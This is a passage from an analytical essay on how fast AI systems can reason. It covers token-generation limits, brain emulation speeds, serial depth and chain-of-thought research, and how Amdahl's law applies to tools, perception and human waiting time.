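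This is a good reason not to assume that the first general systems will be fast at everything, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay slow. A developer with enough hardware to train a model can usually run many copies of it, and could run far fewer to make each one faster. Steinhardt estimates that the computation used to train a model in 2030 would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls quickly, as Epoch AI argues in the same article, and cheaper models are often faster.

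A slow first system is most plausible if running one copy takes a whole data centre. There would then be no other copies to give up for more speed, and the delays between chips would already be at their worst.

### Brain emulations then and now

In 2011, Logos01 expected early brain emulations to run slower than brains, because neuron simulations at the time were slower. The large simulations of those years support this. In 2009, an IBM team's supercomputer simulation of 1.6 billion simplified neurons ran several hundred times slower than real time. In 2013, a Japanese and German team needed 40 minutes on the K computer in Kobe to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons. That network ran 2,400 times slower than a brain and had about 2% as many neurons as a human brain.

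Simulations have become faster and more detailed since then. In 2025, researchers used K's successor, Fugaku, to simulate a mouse cortex of roughly 10 million neurons in much more biological detail. Each simulated second took about half a minute to run. Several groups have simulated the roughly 77,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface faster than real time. Engineers in Heidelberg have built chips whose circuits physically imitate neurons and run about a thousand times faster than real ones, but each chip has only a few hundred neurons.

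Logos01's prediction still looks right for a first emulation of a whole human brain on general-purpose computers. The Heidelberg chips show that silicon neurons needn't be slow, but connecting billions of them is the hard part, for much the same reason as with language models. Erdil's formula implies that Nvidia chips in 1,024 machines, with eight chips each, take about 115 microseconds to combine their results. If the simulated neurons had to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond, this delay would limit the emulation to at most about nine times the speed of a brain, however quickly the chips did the arithmetic. A purpose-built network would do better, though nobody has built one for a whole brain.

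None of these simulations thinks, so we can't tell from their speeds how much biological detail an emulation would need. An emulation might be much faster or much slower, depending on whether it could leave out most of the detail.

### Clock rates, heat and the speed of light

Processor clocks sped up about a thousandfold between the 1970s and the early 2000s, then levelled off at a few GHz, or billion ticks a second. The fastest desktop processors today reach about 6 GHz. Heat limits the clock rate. The power that a chip draws is roughly proportional to $V^2 f$, where $V$ is the voltage and $f$ the clock rate, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in step with the clock, doubling the clock rate takes eight times the power, and all of that power turns into heat in the same small piece of silicon. Even enthusiasts who cool processors with liquid helium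 have barely passed 9 GHz, so Gwern's 100 GHz would require a very different kind of chip.

The speed of light accounts for little of the delay when a language model's chips exchange data. A signal in a cable covers about 200 metres in the microsecond that Erdil allows for one hop, and neighbouring chips are rarely more than a few metres apart. Nearly all of the microsecond therefore goes on switches, software and waiting, which engineers can reduce. If each exchange took only as long as a signal needs to cross two metres, 300 exchanges would add 3 microseconds to each token.

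Distance constrains the brain emulations in Bostrom's examples. Signals take very roughly 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain. In an emulation running a million times faster, they would have to cross in 10 nanoseconds, which limits the machine to about two metres across. An H100 chip does roughly as many operations a second as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates for the brain, but it draws 700 watts compared with the brain's 20. The millionfold speedup would take about a million of these chips, drawing 700 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. Nobody knows how to cool a machine that small drawing that much power.

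The programmer John Carmack, whom Gwern's essay quotes, imagines a machine of about this power in a swimming pool of coolant. A signal would take 125 nanoseconds to travel the length of a 25-metre pool. This delay alone would limit an emulation in the pool to 80,000 times the speed of a brain.

Bostrom's other example, an emulation at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, looks much easier if we count only arithmetic and distance. It would take 10,000 such chips, 7 megawatts and a building up to 200 metres across, all of which exist. But reading from memory, which limits language models to tens or hundreds of tokens a second, would probably limit an emulation long before the speed of light did. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and if a neuron fires once a second on average, the machine has to look up each connection about once per simulated second. At one byte per connection,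 10,000 chips that each read 8 TB a second could do this at about 800 times the speed of a brain.

### How well supported are the estimates?

Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because they rest on very different kinds of evidence. The table starts with the best-supported estimates.

| Estimate | Where it comes from | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight model | Benchmark in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* | A measurement, on a model well below the current best |
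| At most 234 tokens a second for the same size of model on H100 chips | Erdil | A simple formula that roughly matches the speeds companies reached |
| 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second for large models | Davies and colleagues | A calculation with very short delays and no software overhead |
| 125 times human speed | *What will GPT-2030 look like* | A forecast, a rule that ignores delays, and an uncertain figure for human thought |
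| A program in 10 milliseconds | *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* | A guess about combining many untested changes |
| A mind at a million times human speed | Bostrom's example | A thought experiment with no design behind it |

Steinhardt's estimate would rank higher if it were stated in tokens per second rather than as a multiple of human speed. At his rate for human thought, 125 times human speed is about 1,040 tokens a second. Cerebras has already passed that with a mid-sized model, though it did so with different chips rather than through his trade-off. For a leading model that now writes 70 tokens a second, the upper figures from Davies and colleagues would mean a further 20- to 40-fold increase. This assumes the model is about as large as the ones they studied, which is hard to check because developers rarely publish the size of their leading models.

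## Can reasoning that must go step by step be sped up?

Hardware that produces tokens faster is useful only if reasoning can go faster too. When each step of reasoning depends on the one before, the work often can't be divided among many processors, but it might still run faster on a processor with a higher serial speed. A common objection to the idea of a very fast AI is that more computing power can't speed up hard reasoning because it goes step by step, but this confuses dividing the work among processors with running it on a faster one.

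### Two tasks of a thousand steps

Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices to check, and a processor takes 20 milliseconds to check each one. The checks are independent, so they can be done in any order. A second task also has 1,000 steps of 20 milliseconds each, but it scrambles a single number repeatedly, and each step after the first needs the previous step's result.

| Hardware | 1,000 invoices | 1,000 scramblings |
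|---|---|---|
| One processor | 20 s | 20 s |
| 1,000 processors | 0.02 s | 20 s |
| One processor, ten times as fast | 2 s | 2 s |

A thousand processors are no help at all with the scrambling, but a faster processor helps equally with both tasks.

In 1999, Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published a puzzle that required squaring a number almost 80 trillion times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a huge fixed number. He expected this to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary desktop computer. A few weeks later, a team called Cryptophage finished after two months, using a chip they had configured for the purpose. Nobody had found a way to do the squarings in parallel, but the chip did each one about 20 times faster, partly by working on many digits at once. Similarly, many chips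 can share the work of a single forward pass of a language model, even though each pass has to wait for the one before.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

The serial depth of a problem is the smallest number of steps that have to happen one after another. It can be far smaller than the total number of steps. One person adding up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions. But 512 people can each add two of the numbers at the same time, then 256 people can each add two of those results, and so on, so the total is ready after ten rounds. Adding $n$ numbers this way takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds.

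Computer scientists describe the difference with two classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NC contains the yes-or-no problems that many processors can solve together in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some fixed power of $\log n$. The number of processors must also grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$. For an input of a million items, $(\log_2 n)^2$ is about 400 rounds, whereas one processor needs a million steps just to read the input. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do all the processors' work in turn.

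P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to divide among processors. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of simple logic gates, given its wiring diagram and inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy. Many processors working together can quickly translate any problem in P into such a circuit, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give one for everything in P. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P is larger than NC. Nobody has proved this, so the claim that a P-complete problem is inherently serial rests on a widely accepted conjecture.

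Even if the conjecture is true, it limits only how the number of rounds grows in the worst case. Many individual circuits are easy to evaluate in parallel, and a clever method might still halve the rounds for the hard ones. The theory also doesn't cover how long each round takes, so it gives no reason to think that a chain of 1,000 steps must take 20 seconds rather than two.

### Why language models write out their reasoning

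A language model has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100. A longer question gives each layer more to do at once but adds no layers, so the serial depth of one forward pass stays the same. A transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, can therefore solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰ if it has to answer immediately. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input gets. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs of this limit.

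Following a ball hidden under one of five cups, through a list of swaps of any length, is probably outside that class. A model with a chain of thought can write down where the ball is after each swap. Every token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer and passes through all the layers again, so the serial depth grows with the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain adds for an input of length $n$:

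| Tokens of reasoning | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About $n$ | Among other things, any problem like the cups, where a fixed number of possible states changes with each new item |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

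The last two results assume a slightly modified transformer, and most of the claims about what a model can't do assume that certain classes differ, which again nobody has proved. The results also concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a more recent overview, cites work giving minimum chain lengths for several standard problems. No amount of training would let a transformer of the kind studied solve those problems with shorter chains.

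A problem can need a chain of thought without being inherently serial. Two swaps of cups combine into a single rearrangement, so helpers could combine 1,024 swaps in ten rounds, just as they added 1,024 numbers. A model with 100 layers might learn to do this in one pass. If it writes out 1,024 positions instead, it is using more sequential steps than the problem requires.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

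Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important problems must be solved step by step. They claim that progress in reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They compare a stack of easy sudokus, where many blanks can be filled in independently, with one hard sudoku, where each blank depends on the others. The stack and the hard sudoku may take the same total work, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

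Their theoretical evidence is strong for some idealised systems. In Rule 110, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The rule has just eight cases, but they are enough to run any computer program. If the conjecture about P and NC is true, predicting a cell a million rows later therefore generally requires working through the rows in order. Perfectly elastic billiard balls can also be arranged into a computer, so the same holds for predicting their positions. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems in which even approximately good choices require serial computation.

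The evidence from trained systems is weaker. In one experiment the paper cites, a network controlling a simulated humanoid did better with eight layers of 256 units than with four layers of 4,096, so doubling the depth helped more than multiplying the width by 16. The paper also cites programs for the board game Hex, which played better when they searched more positions. But a program can search many positions at once, so this result doesn't show that serial computation in particular helped. For mathematics, the paper points out that solving a school problem means working out linked quantities in order, which resembles a P-complete problem. School problems have only a handful of linked quantities, though, so the resemblance is poor evidence that they need long chains of steps.

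Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most practical cases of a serial problem, or get close enough to the right answer. They still want engineers to build processors with higher serial speed, because serial problems are hard to split into parts that run in parallel, and they give Cerebras's wafer-scale chip as an example. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the objection that serial reasoning can't go faster.

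They also prove that a diffusion model whose underlying network has a fixed depth stays inside TC⁰, however many times it revises its answer. Diffusion language models might therefore be faster but worse at problems that need long chains of reasoning. However, the proof assumes that the model is well trained and that the answer's complexity doesn't grow with the problem, while a written solution usually does grow. A diffusion model could also get serial depth by writing its reasoning in blocks, one after another.

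### One long chain or many short attempts?

A model limited to 24,000 tokens can use them on one chain of thought, or on six separate attempts of 4,000 tokens each, followed by a vote on the answer. If the six attempts run at the same time, they take about a sixth as long as the single chain, but whether they do as well depends on the problem.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a problem on which short attempts are almost useless. The model gets a shuffled list of links between numbered points and has to decide which of two end points connects to the start. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths of length $L$. An idealised reasoner that looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always find the answer with $L - 1$ lookups. With $(L-2)/2$ or fewer, it has exactly a 50% chance of being right, and taking a vote among a million such attempts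 doesn't improve those odds.

They then trained small models on networks with detours and dead ends. On networks with five stages, a model that had learned to write out its whole search, wrong turns included, always found the right end point. A model that had learned to write only the shortest route never found a valid path in testing. By the formula that Mirtaheri and colleagues use, a search that guesses at each junction takes the shortest route through $d$ stages with probability

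$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{\,d-1}},$$

which is 1 in 768 for five stages. About 3,500 such attempts would be needed for a 99% chance of at least one success. Full-size language models showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, and voting became useful only after that. Past some length, a longer chain added little, and more attempts became the cheaper way to improve. (Finding a route through a network is in NC, so this is another case where the need for a long chain comes from the model.)

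On ordinary exam questions, Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models equal token limits for successive attempts, each building on the previous ones, and for independent attempts. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. These are averages over the five models, with the successive attempts first and the independent ones second:

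| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.0% / 45.3% | 51.3% / 37.3% | 69.3% / 64.1% |
| 6 | 72.0% / 53.3% | 65.3% / 40.7% | 70.8% / 66.9% |
| 9 | 72.7% / 54.7% | 64.0% / 44.7% | 71.5% / 67.2% |

Successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, but most of their improvement came between three and six attempts. Going from six to nine attempts left the score unchanged or lower in 9 of 15 cases.

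The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains part of the lead. An independent attempt that needs 10,000 tokens never reaches an answer, while a successive attempt can continue from where the last one stopped. The paper's figures also don't quite match. It reports 66.7% for one model on AIME 2024 with six successive attempts, but its breakdown by voting method lists no score above 56.7% for the same setup, which would only tie with the independent attempts.

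Other experiments from 2025 had similar results. *L1*, a paper on controlling how long models reason, found that voting helped, but almost always less than a longer chain of thought with the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which tested how reliably models carry out long tasks, found that a vote among many quick answers from a small Gemma model was less effective than its chain of thought with the same number of tokens. The paper contrasts this with mathematics, where earlier work had found voting highly competitive.

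The advantage of more steps largely disappears once the first attempt is long enough. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) let models use up to 131,072 tokens on a single answer to a mathematics or programming problem, 32 times Sharma and Chopra's limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems in one attempt, 48 when it could criticise and revise its answer, and 52 when it chose among three independent attempts. Qwen3-Next solved 31 in one attempt and 30 with either method. On tasks that involved operating apps, regularly reviewing its own work reduced Flash's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%. The methods had equal limits but differed in actual spending. On the mathematics problems, Flash's revisions cost 9.6 cents per problem and its three attempts cost 17.6 cents.

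Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* that revision stops helping because models get stuck on early answers. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, 53.8% of runs settled within their first four rounds on a set of answers that they were then unlikely to leave. Sometimes those answers were wrong even though another run of the same model had found the right one. With a single model, refining an answer didn't consistently solve more problems than the same number of independent attempts. When the researchers switched at random between a strong model and two weaker ones, refinement solved more in almost every case, apparently because the weaker models moved the strong one away from answers it was stuck on. They didn't test any leading models, so it is unclear how often those get stuck.

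Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that this happens often, and describes a method that votes only among the shortest chains. One likely reason is that a model keeps writing after it has gone wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes forcing a model to keep reasoning by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". Doing this up to six times improved the results somewhat.

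The method that uses the least computation isn't always the fastest. In *UniT* (2026), a study of models that generate and edit images, making four versions in succession worked about as well as picking the best of ten independent ones. The successive method generated fewer images, but the ten independent images could be generated at the same time, taking one round instead of four. If a problem needs a long chain of steps, parallel attempts can't replace it, and only faster steps or a better method can bring the answer sooner.

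### Faster thought and more thought

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a similar distinction for whole civilisations. He argues that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time, which he also calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. Intel didn't hire twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because later discoveries depended on earlier ones. A faster mind can get through more of these dependent steps in a year, but adding more minds may not have the same effect.

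Yudkowsky's chess example is a game Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members would have, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that many minds connected only by speech combine poorly. He later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example considerably. Copies of one AI might also combine better than people do, since they could share skills without years of teaching.

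Yudkowsky calculates that a 2013 processor could do about 100 trillion operations one after another in a day. A conversation that had run nonstop for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. But as he acknowledges, one operation accomplishes much less than one remark. Tokens are a better measure of how many steps of reasoning a language model can take, and at 50 tokens a second it writes about 4.3 million a day.

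The usual reply is that extra thinking brings diminishing returns. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version that he doesn't hold, in which each further improvement of the same size takes exponentially more work. Work $w$ then achieves only about $\log w$, and a million brilliant minds accomplish little more than one does.

Chess engines are a good test because a program can play against a copy of itself that has more time. Andreas Strangmüller, who tests engines, matched the engine Komodo against copies with twice as long to think. The first doubling, from 10 to 20 seconds a game, gained about 140 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. With that gain, the copy with more time could expect to score 69 points from 100 games. The last doubling, from 21 to 43 minutes, gained only about 50 Elo points, for an expected score of 57. Part of the decline comes from chess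 itself, because very strong players draw most of their games, which leaves little room to improve.

A large speedup is still very useful despite these diminishing returns. Making an engine 100 times faster is the same as doubling its thinking time about 6.6 times. If each doubling were worth 50 rating points, the faster engine would gain about 330 points, and its expected score against the slower version would be 87 out of 100.

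The reply also applies only to someone who uses the extra speed to think longer. Users of Claude Opus 5.5 wait 627 seconds for an answer at its highest effort setting, and hardware ten times as fast would give them the same answer in about 63 seconds. The evidence from chess gives no reason to think an answer is less valuable when it arrives sooner. Likewise, researchers who think ten times as fast would finish a century of theoretical work in ten years, even if each decade's work were harder than the last, provided they don't have to wait for experiments.

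### Can a better method shorten the chain?

The savings account from the example with a thousand clerks has a shortcut even if the interest rate changes every year, as long as the bank sets the rates in advance. The clerks can multiply the yearly growth factors in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 years in ten rounds. Rivest's puzzle also has a shortcut, but only for someone who knows the two prime numbers he multiplied to get his huge fixed number. That person needs only about 2,000 squarings instead of 80 trillion.

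Today's language models probably write many steps that their problems don't require. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's tests while using about a third as many tokens. Yudkowsky expected that an AI designed by people would start with a huge excess of serial steps, and that better algorithms would speed up its thinking more than faster chips would. Chess again supports his view. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match Kasparov, but a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second.

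People shorten their own reasoning by inventing concepts. The forum post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* gives the example of a two-line algebra proof that would be very long without the named theorems it relies on. Its author argues that people do work involving hundreds or thousands of steps mostly by packing the steps into concepts like these. Models learn such concepts from their training text, but the author doubted that the models of early 2025 could create new ones. This is a reasonable doubt about whether models could shorten their reasoning in an unfamiliar field, but it doesn't affect how fast they can use existing concepts.

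Asking for less can also shorten a chain, but only if a coarser answer is good enough. Liu and colleagues suggest looking only a limited number of moves ahead, or replacing a hard question with a coarser one. For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime, although nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find its factors.

Better reasoning methods sometimes take more steps. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that found valid paths in 21% of three-stage networks and repeatedly trained it on its own successful answers. After four rounds it succeeded in 92%, and its chains of reasoning had grown longer because it had learned to recover from wrong turns instead of guessing the route. A model can safely skip steps only if it can do the skipped work some other way.

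When a shorter chain can solve the problem, it also leaves fewer chances for mistakes. If every step must be right and each is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 100 steps 90% of the time. Faster hardware doesn't improve these odds by itself, but it gives the model time to check its steps. If checking caught nine out of ten errors, the 1,000-step chain would also succeed about 90% of the time. Even if checking doubled the number of steps, a processor ten times as fast would finish the checked chain in a fifth of the original time.

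## Do perception, tools and experiments set the pace?

A processor ten times as fast finishes a job in a tenth of the time only if the job is all computation on that processor. Most jobs also involve running other programs, waiting for replies and watching for something to happen. Suppose a ten-hour task consists of six hours of thinking, one of running tools and three of waiting for people or deliveries. Making the thinking 100 times faster cuts it to less than four minutes, but the other four hours remain, so the whole task takes 4.06 hours and is done about 2.5 times as fast.

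Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share $p$ of the time goes on something that becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/k}.$$

In the example $p$ is 0.6. Thinking ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 2.2, and even infinitely fast thinking gives only 2.5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, shortening the three hours of waiting would help far more.

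### One law, two opposite conclusions

Gwern's trading firm, which can at most double its speed while it keeps a human overseer, is an example of Amdahl's law. His essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies the law to anyone who works with narrow tools, because the tools keep getting faster and people don't. If a person does the thinking in the ten-hour task, making the tool instant saves one hour, while replacing the person with a thinker 100 times as fast saves almost six. Gwern concludes that firms will want to replace the person as soon as a general AI is slightly better at using the tools, even if it never matches any tool at its speciality. He is answering Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence in the marketplace.

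Firms could instead move the person's skills into tools one at a time. Gwern replies that if they move every skill, including choosing the right tool, the tools together amount to a general AI. If they leave some skills out, a general AI would take over that work. He seems right that firms have an incentive to replace the person with a general AI, but its strength depends on how much of the job's time the person takes up. If the person's thinking takes up 5% of the time, even an infinitely fast replacement would shorten the job by only 5%, and a firm might prefer to keep somebody it can hold responsible.

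Skeptics of fast AI progress use the same arithmetic. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Bostrom's scenario of an AI that goes from human level to an overwhelming advantage within days or hours. It argues that new technologies need experiments on real physical systems, which computing power can't speed up, and that factories, energy supplies, staff and permits would take years or decades to put in place. If thinking takes up a tenth of the time in such a project, infinitely fast thinking speeds the project up by 11%.

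So Gwern and the critics accept the same law but disagree about the value of $p$. Nobody can measure $p$ for a future AI's projects, but researchers have measured it for much of what AI agents do today.

### How soon can a mind notice something?

Perception time is the time a system needs to register a new observation, however fast it reasons. Part of it depends on the sensor. An ordinary video camera delivers 30 frames a second, so up to 33 milliseconds can pass before a frame shows a change. Other sources are much slower. If a government publishes unemployment figures once a month, even the fastest system gets only twelve observations a year.

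Bostrom's point that a very fast mind would see the world in slow motion therefore assumes very fast eyes. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed and watching through an ordinary camera would wait five and a half minutes of its own time for each new frame. The falling teacup would appear as 13 or 14 still pictures spread over an hour and a quarter. To see motion as smoothly as people see a film, the emulation would need about 240,000 frames a second. Specialised cameras can record at that rate, but the emulation would also have to process the frames.

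Animals differ a lot in how fast they perceive. Biologists measure this by speeding up a flashing light until the animal no longer responds to separate flashes. This happens at roughly 60 flashes a second for people, about 15 for leatherback turtles, and well over 200 for some flies. Flies don't reason faster than people, so fast perception isn't evidence of fast thought.

A language model also has to read what the sensor or tool delivers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. At a typical step, the model's context held about 119,000 tokens from earlier steps and 875 new ones. The operator's software stores the results of processing the old tokens, so the model normally reads only the new ones. If the user is away too long, the operator deletes these results and the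 model has to read everything again. These repeats caused 3.8 times as much reading as the new text did.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex also has a delay of 3.1 seconds per step before the first token, which includes reading, network delays and queueing. A typical Codex step then generates 184 tokens at about 61 tokens a second, which takes another three seconds. If a new chip generated tokens ten times faster but didn't shorten the first delay, the step would shrink from 6.1 seconds to 3.4. Amdahl's law therefore applies even within the part of the job that people usually count as thinking.

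Eric Jang, who works on humanoid robots at the company 1X, describes AI systems by how often they can react. In his essay *Ultra Instinct*, he puts the delay before a chat model's first token at about half a second and calls such models "1-2hz intelligence", because they respond once or twice a second. People switch between speaking and listening at 5 to 10 hertz, by his estimate, and decide where to look or put their hands and feet at about 10. Talking to a voice assistant therefore feels like a phone call on a bad line. An assistant that reacted within 100 milliseconds could see from your face that you wanted to interrupt. (At the other end of Jang's scale are trees, whose growth looks purposeful only in time-lapse.)

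Jang has a commercial interest in robots, and his rates are rough, but his comparison usefully separates reaction speed from writing speed. A model that writes 20 times faster than a typist can still take several times longer than a person to notice a raised hand. He also points out that human senses take in about a billion bits a second. Nobody has yet built software that can reduce that much sight, sound and touch data to a few useful tokens as it arrives.

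### When the world doesn't wait

Most tests of AI agents pause while the model thinks. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three simple video games that keep running. In one the player crosses a busy road, another is Snake, and in the third two cooks share a kitchen. The game moved forward each time the model had written a fixed number of tokens, using a default move if the model hadn't chosen one by then.

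A DeepSeek model that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 when it had 4,000, because the cars or the snake in the game had moved before it finished planning. A quicker model kept up at every pace, but its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues also ran two models side by side. One planned without interruption, and the other read the unfinished plan just before each deadline and chose a move. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the pace increased.

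Even the fastest pace was very slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service needed 0.047 seconds per token, so 4,000 tokens took more than three minutes, and the game of Snake moved only one square in that time. Hardware that wrote 1,500 tokens a second, instead of the service's 21 or so, would produce the same reasoning in less than three seconds. Faster serial speed would help directly here, because the model already played well when it had enough time.

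Better training also helps. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. A version trained in the usual way, with the game waiting for each move, lost at least 97% of its reward when it had only 50 tokens per step instead of 400. The researchers then trained another version in games that kept moving, inserting new observations into its context while it reasoned and gradually increasing the pace. It lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new kind. Both versions had the same number of tokens, so much of the first version's failure came from how it used its time.

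Late answers matter in office work too. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, simulated jobs such as pausing a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. The software keeps applying the model's last answer until a new one arrives, so every delay leaves an outdated decision in force. Suppose the right decision changes $K$ times during a period $T$, and each new answer arrives $L$ seconds late. As long as every decision lasts longer than $L$, a model that never makes a mistake is right for a share

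$$1 - \frac{K L}{T}$$

of the period. With a delay of 2.35 seconds and a change every minute, this is 96%. With a change every five seconds, it is 53%.

That delay is the median for GPT-6 Astra at its lowest effort setting. Astra gave the right decision 99.9% of the time when Lin and Wang ignored lateness, but when they counted it, the right decision was in force only 49.5% of the time, averaged over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds. A specialised model called Jev, which responds in 0.23 seconds, scored 62.4% with lateness ignored and 58.5% with it counted. The best combination, a fast model with Astra correcting it, reached 69.48%. The scenarios were invented, and Lin and Wang combined separate recordings of the two models instead of running them together. Still, when updates came every eight seconds, Astra did best of the single models they compared in detail, as we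 would expect from the formula.

More speed stops helping once the environment becomes the limit. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models fought each other in the video game Street Fighter, which handles about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds gains nothing. The best model had 3 billion weights and responded in 195 milliseconds. A model half that size responded in 142 milliseconds but did much worse because it chose worse moves.

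In a simulated stock market, Kang and colleagues found that a model with 14 billion weights and a delay of 713 milliseconds earned 26.5% in a day. A model with 7 billion weights lost 7.25%, although it was nearly twice as fast. The prices came from two shares on 5 August 2024, when markets around the world fell sharply, so similar returns are unlikely on an ordinary trading day.

### Waiting for tools

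The share of time that agents spend waiting for tool calls varies widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model's computation took 71–98% of the running time on its benchmarks. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) describes a chemistry agent that calls a program to work out the shapes a molecule can take. For heavy molecules, that program took 85–88% of the time.

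Four other papers from 2026 give figures in between: *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues), *SPORK*, *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* and *AgentCgroup*. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to each share.

| Work | Share of time on tools | Largest speed-up from an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmarks (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*) | 2–29% | 3.4 to 50 times |
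| Database enquiries and web research (*SPORK*) | 16–37% | 2.7 to 6.3 times |
| Coding and research tasks (Park and colleagues) | 13–48% | 2.1 to 7.7 times |
| Coding (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 39% | 2.6 times |
| Coding, with start-up time (*AgentCgroup*) | 55–60% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Developers' daily coding (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Answering questions from stored documents (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 62% | 1.6 times |
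| Chemistry with heavy molecules (*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*) | 85–88% | 1.1 to 1.2 times |

Most tool calls are quick, which these averages don't show. In the developers' sessions, only 4% of calls took longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time. For a typical request, the model took 28.8 seconds and the tools took 0.3. A faster model would therefore greatly speed up most requests but hardly affect the few with long tool calls, such as a full run of a test suite. Call times in the web research in *SPORK* were similarly uneven. Half of the calls returned within 1.19 seconds, while the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

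The figure of 60% also overstates how much of the delay comes from other software. Zhu and colleagues count the agent's questions to its user as tool time. They also count work the agent hands to another copy of the model, which a faster model would shorten too. Some of the rest is avoidable overhead. For Codex, 18.6% of the measured tool time was spent outside the tool itself, on steps like starting a program or getting permission to run it.

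As models speed up, tools will take a larger share of the time. If the model in the developers' sessions ran ten times faster and nothing else changed, the tools' share would rise from 60% to about 94%. But tools are software too, so engineers can speed them up by rewriting them, running them on better hardware or starting a likely call before the model has finished writing the request. Engineers have had little reason to save half a second on a program when its users take a minute to read the output.

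### Waiting for people

In the same sessions, the agents spent far longer waiting for their users than for their tools. The users' reading, thinking, typing, meals and sleep made up 92.3% of the total time. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at an hour to limit the effect of long breaks, users accounted for 64.3% of the time, tools for 21.2% and the model for 14.5%. On those figures, an infinitely fast model would speed up a session by a factor of less than 1.2. But the users may have been doing other useful work in the gaps, so the length of a session is a poor measure of the time lost to waiting.

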